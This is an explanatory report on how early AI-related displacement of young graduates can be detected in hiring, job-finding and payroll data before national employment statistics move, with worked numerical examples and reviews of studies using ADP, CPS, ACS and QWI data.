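# Detecting early AI labour displacement among new graduates before aggregate statistics move

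## Why can graduate hiring fall while national employment figures hold steady?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, spread quickly among office workers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of the tasks it does well, such as routine research, first drafts and simple programming, are ones employers used to give new recruits. Economists looking for early effects of AI on work therefore pay close attention to recent graduates, people in their twenties with a bachelor's degree. They look for displacement, which means work lost to AI because an employer either dismisses someone or doesn't fill a post that would otherwise have gone to a new hire.

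National statistics have looked stable. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*), which is weak but hardly a collapse. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described the country as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

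In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of several million US workers and found no economy-wide displacement. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal also judge AI's overall effect on employment to be small, but allow that it may be creating pockets of disruption that aggregate data do not easily reveal. Both can be true mainly because a large fall in employment within a small group barely changes the national total.

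### Jobs that nobody fills

Employment in any occupation, firm or country obeys a simple identity:

next period's employment = this period's employment + hires − separations

A separation is the end of a job, by quitting, dismissal or the expiry of a contract. An employer can make the same cut in staff by raising separations or by reducing hires, but the two affect different people. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that restricting recruitment can protect people who already have jobs while reducing opportunities for outsiders, whereas dismissals and non-renewed contracts hurt existing workers. A hiring freeze reduces new hires without increasing dismissals, so it affects almost entirely people who are trying to get hired.

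In a hypothetical occupation of 1,000,000 people, 50,000 leave each year and employers hire 50,000, including 20,000 new graduates, so employment is steady. Employers then find that AI can do much of the junior work and halve their graduate intake to 10,000, changing nothing else. Total hires fall to 40,000, and a year later the occupation has 990,000 workers, so a 50% fall in graduate hiring has reduced employment by only 1%.

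The gap between those two percentages closes slowly. Suppose that 5% of the workforce leaves every year, and that graduates join at 22 and stay at least until they turn 26:

| Years after the cut | Total employment | Workers aged 22–25 | Graduates hired in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before) | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 990,000 (−1.0%) | 70,000 (−12.5%) | 10,000 (−50%) |
| 2 | 980,500 (−2.0%) | 60,000 (−25%) | 10,000 (−50%) |
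| 4 | 962,900 (−3.7%) | 40,000 (−50%) | 10,000 (−50%) |

If nothing else changed, the occupation would eventually settle at 800,000 workers, the size at which 5% leaving equals 40,000 arriving, but it would take decades to get close. The number of young workers falls much faster because everyone who turns 26 leaves the 22–25 group, even if they keep the same job, so the group shrinks unless enough new young workers join it. Meng and Chen therefore add a term when they apply the identity to an age group, so that employment changes by hires, minus separations, plus or minus the people who age into or out of the group. In the table, hiring shows the full shock in the first year, while the young headcount takes four years to catch up, and total employment has barely moved by then.

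Even the 1% fall may never appear. If the same employers hired 10,000 extra experienced workers in place of the missing graduates, total employment would stay at 1,000,000 and graduate entry would still halve. Many of the graduates who miss out also take other jobs, so national employment need not fall at all.

These losses can also be too small to show in national figures. The invented occupation loses 10,000 jobs in its first year, about 0.006% of the 163.6 million people in work in the US in October 2026. The monthly household survey cannot reliably distinguish a change in employment smaller than about 650,000 from sampling noise, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), so cutting their number by a tenth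 at every firm in that sample would lower total employment there by less than 1%.

The evidence so far suggests that reduced hiring matters more than dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the shortfall in their payroll data mainly to fewer hires, and Tucker (2026) reached the same conclusion in *You're (not) Hired* using government records of employers' workforces.

### Employed, unemployed or neither

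US government statisticians place every civilian aged 16 or over, apart from people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, in one of three groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* sets out the rules:

- **Employed** people did any work at all for pay or profit in the survey week, or were temporarily away from a job. Part-time and temporary work both qualify, as do 15 hours or more of unpaid work in a family business.
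- **Unemployed** people had no job, were available to start one, and had made at least one active effort to find work in the previous four weeks. Sending a résumé is an active effort; reading job advertisements is not. Workers waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also belong here, whether or not they are searching.
- Everyone else is **outside the labour force**.

The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, and the participation rate is the labour force as a share of the population these rules cover. In October 2026, 163.6 million people were employed, 7.1 million were unemployed and 105.0 million were outside the labour force. Of those outside it, 6.0 million said they wanted a job.

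When an employer leaves a post unfilled, the graduate who would have taken it can end up in any of the three groups. A would-be financial analyst who works ten hours a week in a café is employed. If she has no job and applied for one last week, she is unemployed. If she gave up looking in the spring, or has started a master's degree and is not looking for work, she is outside the labour force. Only unemployment raises the headline unemployment rate, and giving up the search lowers it. Something like this happened nationally in November 2026. The rate slipped from 4.1% to 4.0% while the labour force shrank by about 178,000, as Rainey noted, so the fall did not come from more people finding work.

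Analysts watch the US Department of Labor's weekly figures on unemployment insurance claims for early signs of layoffs. These figures do not include graduates looking for their first job, because they have not yet earned the right to benefits.

### What each source of data counts

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households, some 110,000 people, and ask what each member was doing in the week that usually includes the 12th of the month. A household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more. Researchers can therefore follow the same person from one month to the next and calculate a job-finding rate, the share of a group that starts a new job in a given month. The CPS covers people with and without work, and records their age, education and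 occupation. Young workers in a particular set of occupations make up only a small part of the sample, so estimates for them are noisy.

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) measure employment, hires, separations and earnings. The Census Bureau calculates them from the wage records of state unemployment insurance systems, according to its *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)*. Because they use records instead of interviews, they are far better than the CPS for small groups. However, the latest quarter is typically three quarters old on the day of release, according to the Census Bureau's *National QWI (NQWI) Data*. The QWI also leave out people with no job and classify workers by industry, not occupation, so researchers have to estimate an industry's exposure to AI from the mix of occupations it employs.

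The QWI includes one series that counts every hire in a quarter and another that counts only hires still with the employer when the quarter ends. Meng and Chen showed that the same relative fall in young workers' employment appears to come mainly from separations when measured with the first series, and mainly from reduced hiring when measured with the second. Neither series is wrong, but anyone claiming that "hiring explains the fall" needs to specify which one they used.

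Private payroll records are available much sooner. ADP, a payroll company, pays more than 26 million US workers, about one in six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a narrower sample of full-time employees under 70 at firms present in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which covers between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Each record includes the worker's age and, usually, a job title that can be matched to an occupation. Titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and where possible the researchers fill the gap with the same worker's title from another month. The sample over-represents large firms, manufacturing, wholesale trade and occupations with high AI exposure, and it excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. It therefore gives an early view of only some employers, and it leaves out people who are unemployed or work part-time.

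The monthly job count in the headlines, such as November's loss of 6,000, comes from a separate official survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which gives precise figures for totals and industries. The official monthly employment figures by demographic group come from the household survey.

### Scoring jobs for exposure to AI

Researchers looking for AI's effect first identify which jobs it could plausibly affect. They start from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in around 800 occupations, and give each occupation an AI exposure score.

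Tyna Eloundou and co-authors produced the most widely used theoretical score of AI exposure. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if that would take additional software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. For example, a job with four equally time-consuming tasks scored 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would have an exposure of 0.625.

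The other kind of score is based on what people do with AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built one, called observed exposure, at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A task counts only if it is theoretically feasible on the Eloundou scale and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they use Claude as an assistant. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. If people used Claude for only one of the four tasks above, and only for assistance, the job's observed exposure would be 0.125.

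Theoretical and observed exposure can differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure covers 94% of tasks, while Claude's observed coverage is 33%. Authorising drug refills has the maximum theoretical score of 1, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The theoretical score is dated because it reflects language models as they were in early 2023. Observed exposure updates with use, but it covers only one company's customers and uses the theoretical score as a filter, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures.

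Neither score predicts job losses. A tool that makes a programmer twice as fast can reduce the number of programmers an employer needs, or it can make software so much cheaper that customers order more and the employer needs as many as before. Researchers use the scores only to rank occupations, often in five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed. The quintiles can contain different numbers of workers. In the Stanford lab's ADP sample, the most exposed quintile had 38.3% of employment in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%.

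Exposure scores are assigned to occupations, and the CPS classifies unemployed people by the last job they held. A graduate who has never had a job therefore has no score under any scoring method and is left out of comparisons of unemployment in exposed and unexposed work.

### Comparing changes between groups

A fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs could come from AI, a recession or there being fewer 22-year-olds. The standard way to narrow this down is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the exposed group over the same period. A triple difference then subtracts the same calculation for older workers. In the invented figures below, employment in every group starts at 100.

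| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Young, other jobs | 100 | 108 | +8 |
| Older, exposed jobs | 100 | 106 | +6 |
| Older, other jobs | 100 | 109 | +9 |

For young workers, the difference-in-differences is −10 − 8 = −18. Subtracting the change in other jobs removes anything that affected all young workers equally, such as the size of their generation. For older workers, the same calculation gives 6 − 9 = −3, a mild weakness in exposed jobs that isn't specific to young workers. The triple difference is −18 − (−3) = −15.

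Published estimates usually apply the same steps to logarithms of employment, so the subtraction compares proportional changes. With these figures the result is −0.154, which means the ratio of employment in exposed jobs to employment in other jobs fell about 14% among young workers relative to older workers.

A triple difference can be negative without anyone losing a job. If young employment in exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while other young employment rose to 118, the result would still be −15. The method also assumes that, without AI, the gap between young and older workers would have changed in the same way across exposed and other jobs, which no dataset can fully verify. A rise in interest rates that made software firms stop recruiting would violate this assumption. Experienced programmers would keep their jobs while new graduates found no openings, and the triple difference would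 be negative with no AI involved.

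## How far has employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs fallen?

Using ADP payroll records, the most current source, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more AI-exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. They report a 19% shortfall relative to less exposed occupations, where employment grew over the same period. A large government survey shows a much smaller gap for the country as a whole.

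Employers regularly join and leave ADP. If a big software company joined in 2024, the number of young programmers in the records would jump even if no firm had hired any. The researchers therefore use a balanced panel, which keeps only the firms present in every month since January 2021. To study the years before the pandemic, they use a smaller panel of firms present since January 2018. They sort occupations into quintiles by the Eloundou exposure score. *AI and Labor Market Trends*, Chandar's (2026) slides for the California Senate, lists proofreaders, web developers and translators among the most exposed workers, and power-line installers and bus mechanics among the least.

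### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most AI-exposed quintiles of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three.

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The actual fall was smaller, because nearly half of the 21-point difference comes from growth in less exposed work. The measure can also count one person twice. If a graduate becomes a nursing assistant instead of a junior accountant, exposed employment loses a worker and the comparison group gains one.

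The same figures explain why the fall is hard to see from a distance. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so the change for the whole age group was roughly:

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × (+10%) = −6.3% + 4.3% = −2.0%

The actual figure was −1.9%. The age group makes up only about 7% of the sample, and its members in exposed jobs were about 4% of all workers, so an 11% fall among them removes less than half a percent of total employment. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the period. Even in the most exposed quintile, employment across all ages grew by about 4%.

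### The gap by age and occupation

To compare age groups, the researchers calculate the percentage change in each occupation's employment of a given age group from November 2022 to June 2026. They then regress those changes on the occupation's exposure quintile, giving larger occupations more weight. The result for each quintile is its average growth minus the average growth of the least exposed quintile, in percentage points. These are the estimates for firms present since 2018, with no adjustment for other differences between occupations:

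| Age | Fourth quintile | Most exposed quintile | Standard error, most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 | 2.9 |

The true value usually lies within about two standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of an estimate. For the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, that range is about −25 to −11 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Among workers aged 31 and over, the most exposed quintile is indistinguishable from the least exposed.

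The evidence for workers aged 26 to 30 is less clear. Their gap of −4.8 points in the most exposed quintile could be noise, but in the larger panel of firms present since 2021 the gap is −7.4 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is probably not noise. A lasting hiring freeze would eventually produce this pattern, because someone who failed to get an exposed job at 23 in early 2023 was 26 by 2026 and would then be missing from the older group's employment.

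Young workers' employment grew about as fast in the second and third quintiles of AI exposure as in the least exposed quintile. The drop comes between the third quintile, which includes nurses, schoolteachers and lorry drivers, and the fourth, which includes financial analysts, graphic designers and shipping clerks.

The decline extends beyond software, the best-known case. In an earlier version of the paper, with data to September 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-old software developers had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Leaving out every computer occupation only changes the estimate for the most exposed quintile from −19.3 to −19.0 points in the 2021 panel, and leaving out technology firms reduces it to −16.6. Employment of young customer service representatives has followed much the same path as that of developers, while the youngest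 home health aides have gained jobs faster than older ones. About 30% of the most exposed occupations employed more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60% of the least exposed.

The size of the fall also depends on how the researchers handle missing job titles. When they filled in missing titles from the same worker's other months, young employment in the most exposed quintile was 12% below its starting level in June 2026. Without filling any in, it was 8% below. Employment in the less exposed groups grew either way.

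### Delegating work to AI, or working with it

If AI is behind the gap, jobs where people hand whole tasks to it should fare worse than jobs where people use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and type of use. Asking Claude to reformat a document and taking the result counts as automating use. Complementary use includes drafting a marketing plan with Claude over several rounds, asking for an explanation, or having Claude check finished work.

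The researchers included automating, complementary and total use in one regression, so each estimate holds the other two constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. The effect shrank steadily with age, to 3.6 points at 26 to 30 and less than 1 point beyond 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40, including 2.4 points per standard deviation at ages 41 to 49.

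This is the study's most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the gap, and it held up when the researchers repeated the analysis with later releases of the index. But the conversations come from one company's customers, and Claude itself classifies them. The usage data date from 2025 and 2026, after most of the employment change had begun, so they can't show that automating use came first. The two groups of occupations also differ in many other ways. In the March 2025 data, the occupations with the most automating use included accountants and receptionists, while those with the most complementary use included chief executives and registered nurses, for whom demand depends on much besides AI.

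The researchers also compared jobs by the kind of knowledge they need. They had an OpenAI model score 7,514 ADP job titles from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more. This is consistent with AI doing the part of the work that new graduates know from their courses. But the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree, so it is hard to tell whether young workers' employment grew more slowly because AI can do the work or because these occupations employ many graduates.

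### Fewer hires, little change in pay

The researchers count a hire whenever a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation whenever a worker drops off it. They add up hires and separations separately over twelve months and divide each total by the number of workers a year earlier.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen for every age group, in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed. A wave of dismissals would have produced the opposite. The difference is in hiring, where a gap between exposed and less exposed young workers opened after 2022. Movement between age bands or between exposed and unexposed occupations doesn't explain it, because neither flow changed much.

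A general slowdown in hiring could cause some of this decline without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A hiring freeze that affected every employer equally would therefore reduce employment of 22- to 25-year-olds most in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap is similar in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where entry ages differ less. Hiring and separations also affect each other, since employers have fewer posts to refill when fewer people quit.

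Pay has barely responded. Base salaries, adjusted for inflation, followed similar paths across exposure quintiles in every age group. These averages could mislead, because when a firm stops hiring, its remaining young workers have been there longer and earn more, which pushes up the average. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Stayers' pay rose a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, and young new hires' starting pay had no obvious link to exposure. Any differences in pay are small next to the gap of about 20 points in employment.

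The records cover only base pay. Bonuses, commissions and shares matter most in the well-paid occupations that are also the most exposed, so the records may miss some of the adjustment in pay. Wages may also be slow to change, since employers rarely cut advertised salaries in the first years of a slowdown. A series tracking graduate salaries would have missed the fall in employment so far.

### Why the headline went from 13% to 16% to 19%

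The paper's headline figure was 13% in the August 2025 version, 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026. The researchers changed the measure between the second and third figures, so the three are not a single worsening series.

The 13% and 16% figures came from regressions that compared exposure quintiles within the same firm in the same month, so a firm that cut recruitment across the board would not count as evidence about AI. The 19% is the simple ratio calculated above, which does not adjust for what individual firms were doing. On that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, the last month of data behind the 13% figure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the like-for-like change is from 15% to 19% in eleven months. Chandar's slides also contain a 19% figure, but it compares only the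 most and least exposed quintiles, up to April 2026.

The November regression estimate was a decline of 15 log points, which converts to a fall of about 14%. The 16% in the headline is the increase needed to reverse that fall.

The within-firm estimates have become weaker. For the August 2026 version the researchers improved the way they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing job titles. They then reran the August 2025 method on the new data:

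| Young workers, compared with the least exposed quintile | August 2025 version | Same method, data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | −11.7 log points (p = 0.02) | −5.3 log points (p = 0.26) |
| Fourth quintile | −10.5 log points (p = 0.02) | −12.8 log points (p = 0.02) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no true difference. The estimate for the fourth quintile has held, but the one for the most exposed quintile has more than halved and could now be due to chance. With looser rules about which firms to include, it is −6.8 log points and statistically significant. The raw gap has grown, but the evidence for a gap within individual firms has become less robust. Some of the 19% may come from exposed young workers being concentrated in firms that were cutting back anyway.

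### Does the sample match the country?

Employment in the balanced panel grew 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1% for US nonfarm payrolls. When the sample includes firms that enter or leave the ADP data, employment falls 3.7%. The pattern by age and exposure looks similar in both samples, but neither tracks national employment closely.

The monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) is too small to give a reliable answer. It includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, so a handful of people can move the estimate by a fifth. The ADP sample contains 250,000 to 350,000 workers in that age group every month. The American Community Survey (ACS), an annual Census Bureau survey much larger than the CPS, is a better check, but its latest data are for 2024.

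The two sources give different estimates for 2022 to 2024. In the ACS, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1, so the true gap could be zero. In the ADP sample, the gap averaged 13.2 points over the same years. Restricting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP's coverage, hardly changes the ACS figure.

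Breaking the comparison down by sector shows where the disagreement lies. The gaps below are the growth of the most exposed quintile minus that of the least exposed, in percentage points:

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
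| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

ADP and the ACS, which are independent sources, both show employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs falling in professional services, information and finance, the sector that hires many new graduates. The fall there is therefore very unlikely to be an artefact of which employers use ADP. The two sources disagree about education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones.

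Most of the difference between the ADP and ACS estimates comes from differences within sectors, not from ADP's heavier weighting towards professional services. Applying the ACS sector shares to ADP's sector gaps changes the ADP total from −13 to roughly −11 points, still far from the ACS figure of −2.

Part of the disagreement may come from the ACS. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey to reflect new immigration estimates, and it advises users to avoid comparing population totals across years where possible. Counting respondents without weights moves the ACS gap from −2.2 to −4.7 points and roughly halves the positive gap in education, health and public administration. That still leaves more than three-quarters of the disagreement unexplained.

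Another possibility is that young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire found similar work at employers outside the sample, such as hospitals, schools, public agencies or new firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this and warn against applying their figures to the whole economy. If they did find such work, the ADP data correctly show a hiring freeze at established private firms but overstate how many young people were shut out of exposed jobs. The 2024 survey doesn't cover what has happened since, and the ADP gap between the most and least exposed quintiles widened from 13 points to about 20 by mid-2026.

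### What the monthly dashboard adds

The researchers now publish the main series online in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, most recently on 21 October 2026. It shows employment by age and exposure, and for selected occupations such as software developers and stock clerks, with much less delay than official data. At launch it covered 25,000 firms and 4.6 million workers. The lab reports that since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen 3.8% a year in the most exposed quintile and risen 2.0% a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, employment rose in both quintiles, by 1.1% and 2.0% a year respectively, a difference that would hardly attract notice.

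The dashboard also reports men and women separately. In November 2022, 65% of the young women in the sample worked in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI, against about 50% of the young men. Since then, employment in the most exposed quintile has fallen 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men. But over the most recent year, young women's employment fell by 3.6% even in the least exposed quintile, while young men's grew by 1.1%. A decline that extends to the least exposed jobs is hard to attribute to AI, and annual data would have shown it much later.

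The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that the dashboard shows correlations and isn't representative of the US labour market or of all ADP clients. The dashboard uses a moving five-year window, so the set of firms changes slightly with every update. A small revision from one month to the next may therefore reflect a change in the sample and not a change at the firms themselves. The dashboard is best suited to detecting changes in particular groups, which researchers can then check against slower official data.

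### Young workers are not all graduates

The study selects people by age, so its 19% figure covers 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs whether or not they have a degree. The most exposed quintile includes receptionists, bank tellers, office clerks and customer service representatives as well as accountants and software developers.

The researchers can approximate graduates' experience only by occupation, using the share of workers in each occupation who had a degree in 2017. In occupations where at least 70% did, employment has fallen overall, with little difference between the more and less exposed ones. Where at most 30% did, total employment has risen, but the most exposed occupations have lost young workers. Adjusting for degree share cuts the main estimate by about half. In these records, employment is weak across much of the work new graduates train for, and AI exposure is a poor predictor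 of where it is weakest.

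## Do job-finding and hiring rates reveal a freeze earlier?

Job-finding and hiring rates should in principle reveal a freeze earlier, because a freeze cuts the number of new hires at once and headcount only gradually. In US government records, hires of young workers did fall ahead of their employment after late 2022. But survey estimates of hiring are noisy, official records take about a year to appear, and a hiring rate can return to normal while employers are still taking on far fewer people.

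### Linking one month's answers to the next

Job-finding rates rely on the CPS interviewing the same people in successive months. A 23-year-old who reports a job in April that she did not have in March counts as a job start. Two of the eight groups of households surveyed each month are new or returning after a break. They have no interview from the month before, so researchers can link at most three-quarters of the sample.

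Massenkoff and McCrory, who built Anthropic's observed-exposure score, calculated the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who start a job each month in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and the share who start one in occupations with no observed exposure. Suppose 1,000 people of that age answer the survey in both March and April. If 20 have started unexposed jobs by April and 15 have started highly exposed ones, the rates are 2% and 1.5%. Unemployment figures by occupation miss graduates looking for their first job because those graduates have no exposure score. These rates include them when they start work, because the score comes from the job they enter.

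Young people's entry into unexposed jobs held steady at about 2% a month, while their entry into the most exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point, or five fewer starts a month for every 1,000 young people. The two rates diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the job-finding rate in exposed occupations was 14% below its 2022 level, which is only just statistically significant. That average includes 2023, before the rates diverged, so the recent gap is probably larger than 14% if it is real. Workers over 25 had no such fall. Early copies of the paper may have the labels on the chart's two lines reversed, an error Anthropic corrected three days after publication, according to TechInformed.

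Massenkoff and McCrory are cautious about what the fall means. A young person who does not start an exposed job may have stayed in her existing job, taken a different one or gone back to university, and only some of those outcomes are harmful. Surveys also measure job changes less reliably than employment, because a mistake in either month can create a false job start or hide a real one. The whole effect is five people in 1,000, so even a few such mistakes per 1,000 people could distort it.

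### New arrivals in the labour market

Most graduates enter their first job straight from their studies, from outside the labour force. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (January 2026), Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco used linked CPS data to examine which route into AI-exposed jobs had narrowed for 20- to 24-year-olds. They split occupations into three groups by Eloundou score and smoothed every series with a 12-month average.

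Atkinson and Yamco first ruled out two explanations. Young workers in the most exposed jobs had not become more likely to move into unemployment, so layoffs were not the cause. Among people already unemployed, the rate of finding work had fallen by similar amounts regardless of the job's exposure. The difference appeared among people entering the labour force, some of whom find work in their first month while others start out unemployed. The rate at which young entrants went straight into the most exposed jobs had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed jobs had held steady. They compared this with earlier business cycles and concluded that it was not a typical cyclical pattern, though they allow that something else linked to exposure, such as education, could be behind it.

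This finding fits a hiring freeze well, but later data do not confirm it. Meng and Chen followed linked CPS records up to September 2026. In an average month between January and October 2022, about 2.7% of 22- to 25-year-olds without a job moved into the most exposed fifth of occupations. Relative to the change among 30- to 49-year-olds, that rate was 1% higher in the latest period, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% lower to 31% higher. The interval includes both no change and a fall considerably larger than Anthropic's 14%.

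Two differences in method could explain the gap between the studies. Atkinson and Yamco measured from a peak in late 2023, which makes any later decline look larger, while Meng and Chen started from the average for January to October 2022. Meng and Chen also combined unemployed people with those outside the labour force, and Atkinson and Yamco had found weakness only in the second group. Neither choice is wrong, but a signal that depends on them is too fragile to act on alone. Smoothing also delays detection, since a sudden fall shows up in a 12-month average at one-twelfth of its size in the first month and half its size after six. The government also collected no CPS data for October 2025, so nobody can link September to October or October to November.

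### A hiring rate can recover while hiring does not

Employers' administrative records are far less noisy. *You're (not) Hired*, by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, used the QWI to compare 22- to 24-year-olds across industries in each state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, the number of young people hired dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed down. Their employment then fell by 12% over ten quarters, after adjustment for other factors, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. The pattern held across most sectors. Tucker also found signs that some trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

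By early 2025, however, the hiring rate in the exposed industries had largely recovered. Tucker traces the recovery to a smaller workforce, so it does not necessarily mean the freeze had ended. The hiring rate is hires divided by the number of people already employed, so it rises when employment falls.

Take an invented employer with 100 young staff, of whom 30% leave every year and who are all replaced. The employer then cuts hiring from 30 a year to 21 and keeps it there:

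| | Staff at start of year | Hires | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Year 1 | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| Year 2 | 91 | 21 | 23% |
| Year 3 | 85 | 21 | 25% |
| Year 5 | 77 | 21 | 27% |
| Eventually | 70 | 21 | 30% |

The hiring rate has to return to 30%, because staff numbers stop falling only when hires equal leavers. The hiring rate then equals the share of staff who leave, whatever the size of the workforce. An analyst who looked only at the rate would see a sharp dip and then a full recovery, although 9 of every 30 entry-level openings had disappeared permanently.

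Meng and Chen rebuilt Tucker's measures and found the same divergence in the real data. Relative to other industries, the number of young people that exposed industries hired and still employed at the end of the quarter was about 18% lower in the year to early 2025 than in the year to autumn 2022, but their hiring rate was only about 6% lower. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that hiring of exposed young workers fell behind in ADP records, but their rates may have the same problem because they divide by the workforce a year earlier.

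The simplest remedy is to track the number of hires, or divide it by a fixed base such as 2022 employment. CPS job-finding rates also avoid the problem, because their denominator is a group of people, and the number of 22- to 25-year-olds does not shrink when employers stop recruiting them.

### Two ways of counting a hire

The QWI has two hiring series, one for all hires and one for hires still with the employer when the quarter ends, and each has a matching series for separations. Someone who starts in April and leaves in May therefore counts as both a hire and a separation in the first pair and as neither in the second.

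In the following invented example, the employer makes the same number of hires before and after, but more of the new workers leave within weeks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People hired in the quarter | 10 | 10 |
| Of those, gone before the quarter ends | 2 | 5 |
| Longer-serving workers who leave | 8 | 8 |
| All hires minus all separations | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 13 = −3 |
| Retained hires minus longer-serving leavers | 8 − 8 = 0 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

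Staff numbers fall by three in both accountings. The fall is due entirely to higher separations in the first and to lower hiring in the second.

Meng and Chen applied both to the actual fall in young workers' employment in exposed industries. They compared 22- to 24-year-olds with 35- to 44-year-olds, and the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest, in 21 states with long records. From the year before ChatGPT to the end of 2025, the triple difference was −0.178, a relative fall of about 16%. The table shows how much each flow contributes, in log points:

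| | All hires and separations | Hires present at quarter end |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −0.046 | −0.148 |
| Separations | −0.191 | −0.089 |
| Net flow | −0.237 | −0.237 |
| Ageing and differences in definition | +0.059 | +0.059 |
| Change in relative employment | −0.178 | −0.178 |

Hiring accounts for about a fifth of the net flow in the first column and more than three-fifths in the second. The second is the better guide to whether young people are getting jobs that last, but it is a weak one, because it only requires someone to be on the payroll at the end of a quarter, and a person hired on the last day counts. The extra short spells behind the difference are also uncertain. They contribute 0.102 with a standard error of 0.058, and a shift in when employers hire within a quarter could produce them without any job becoming shorter.

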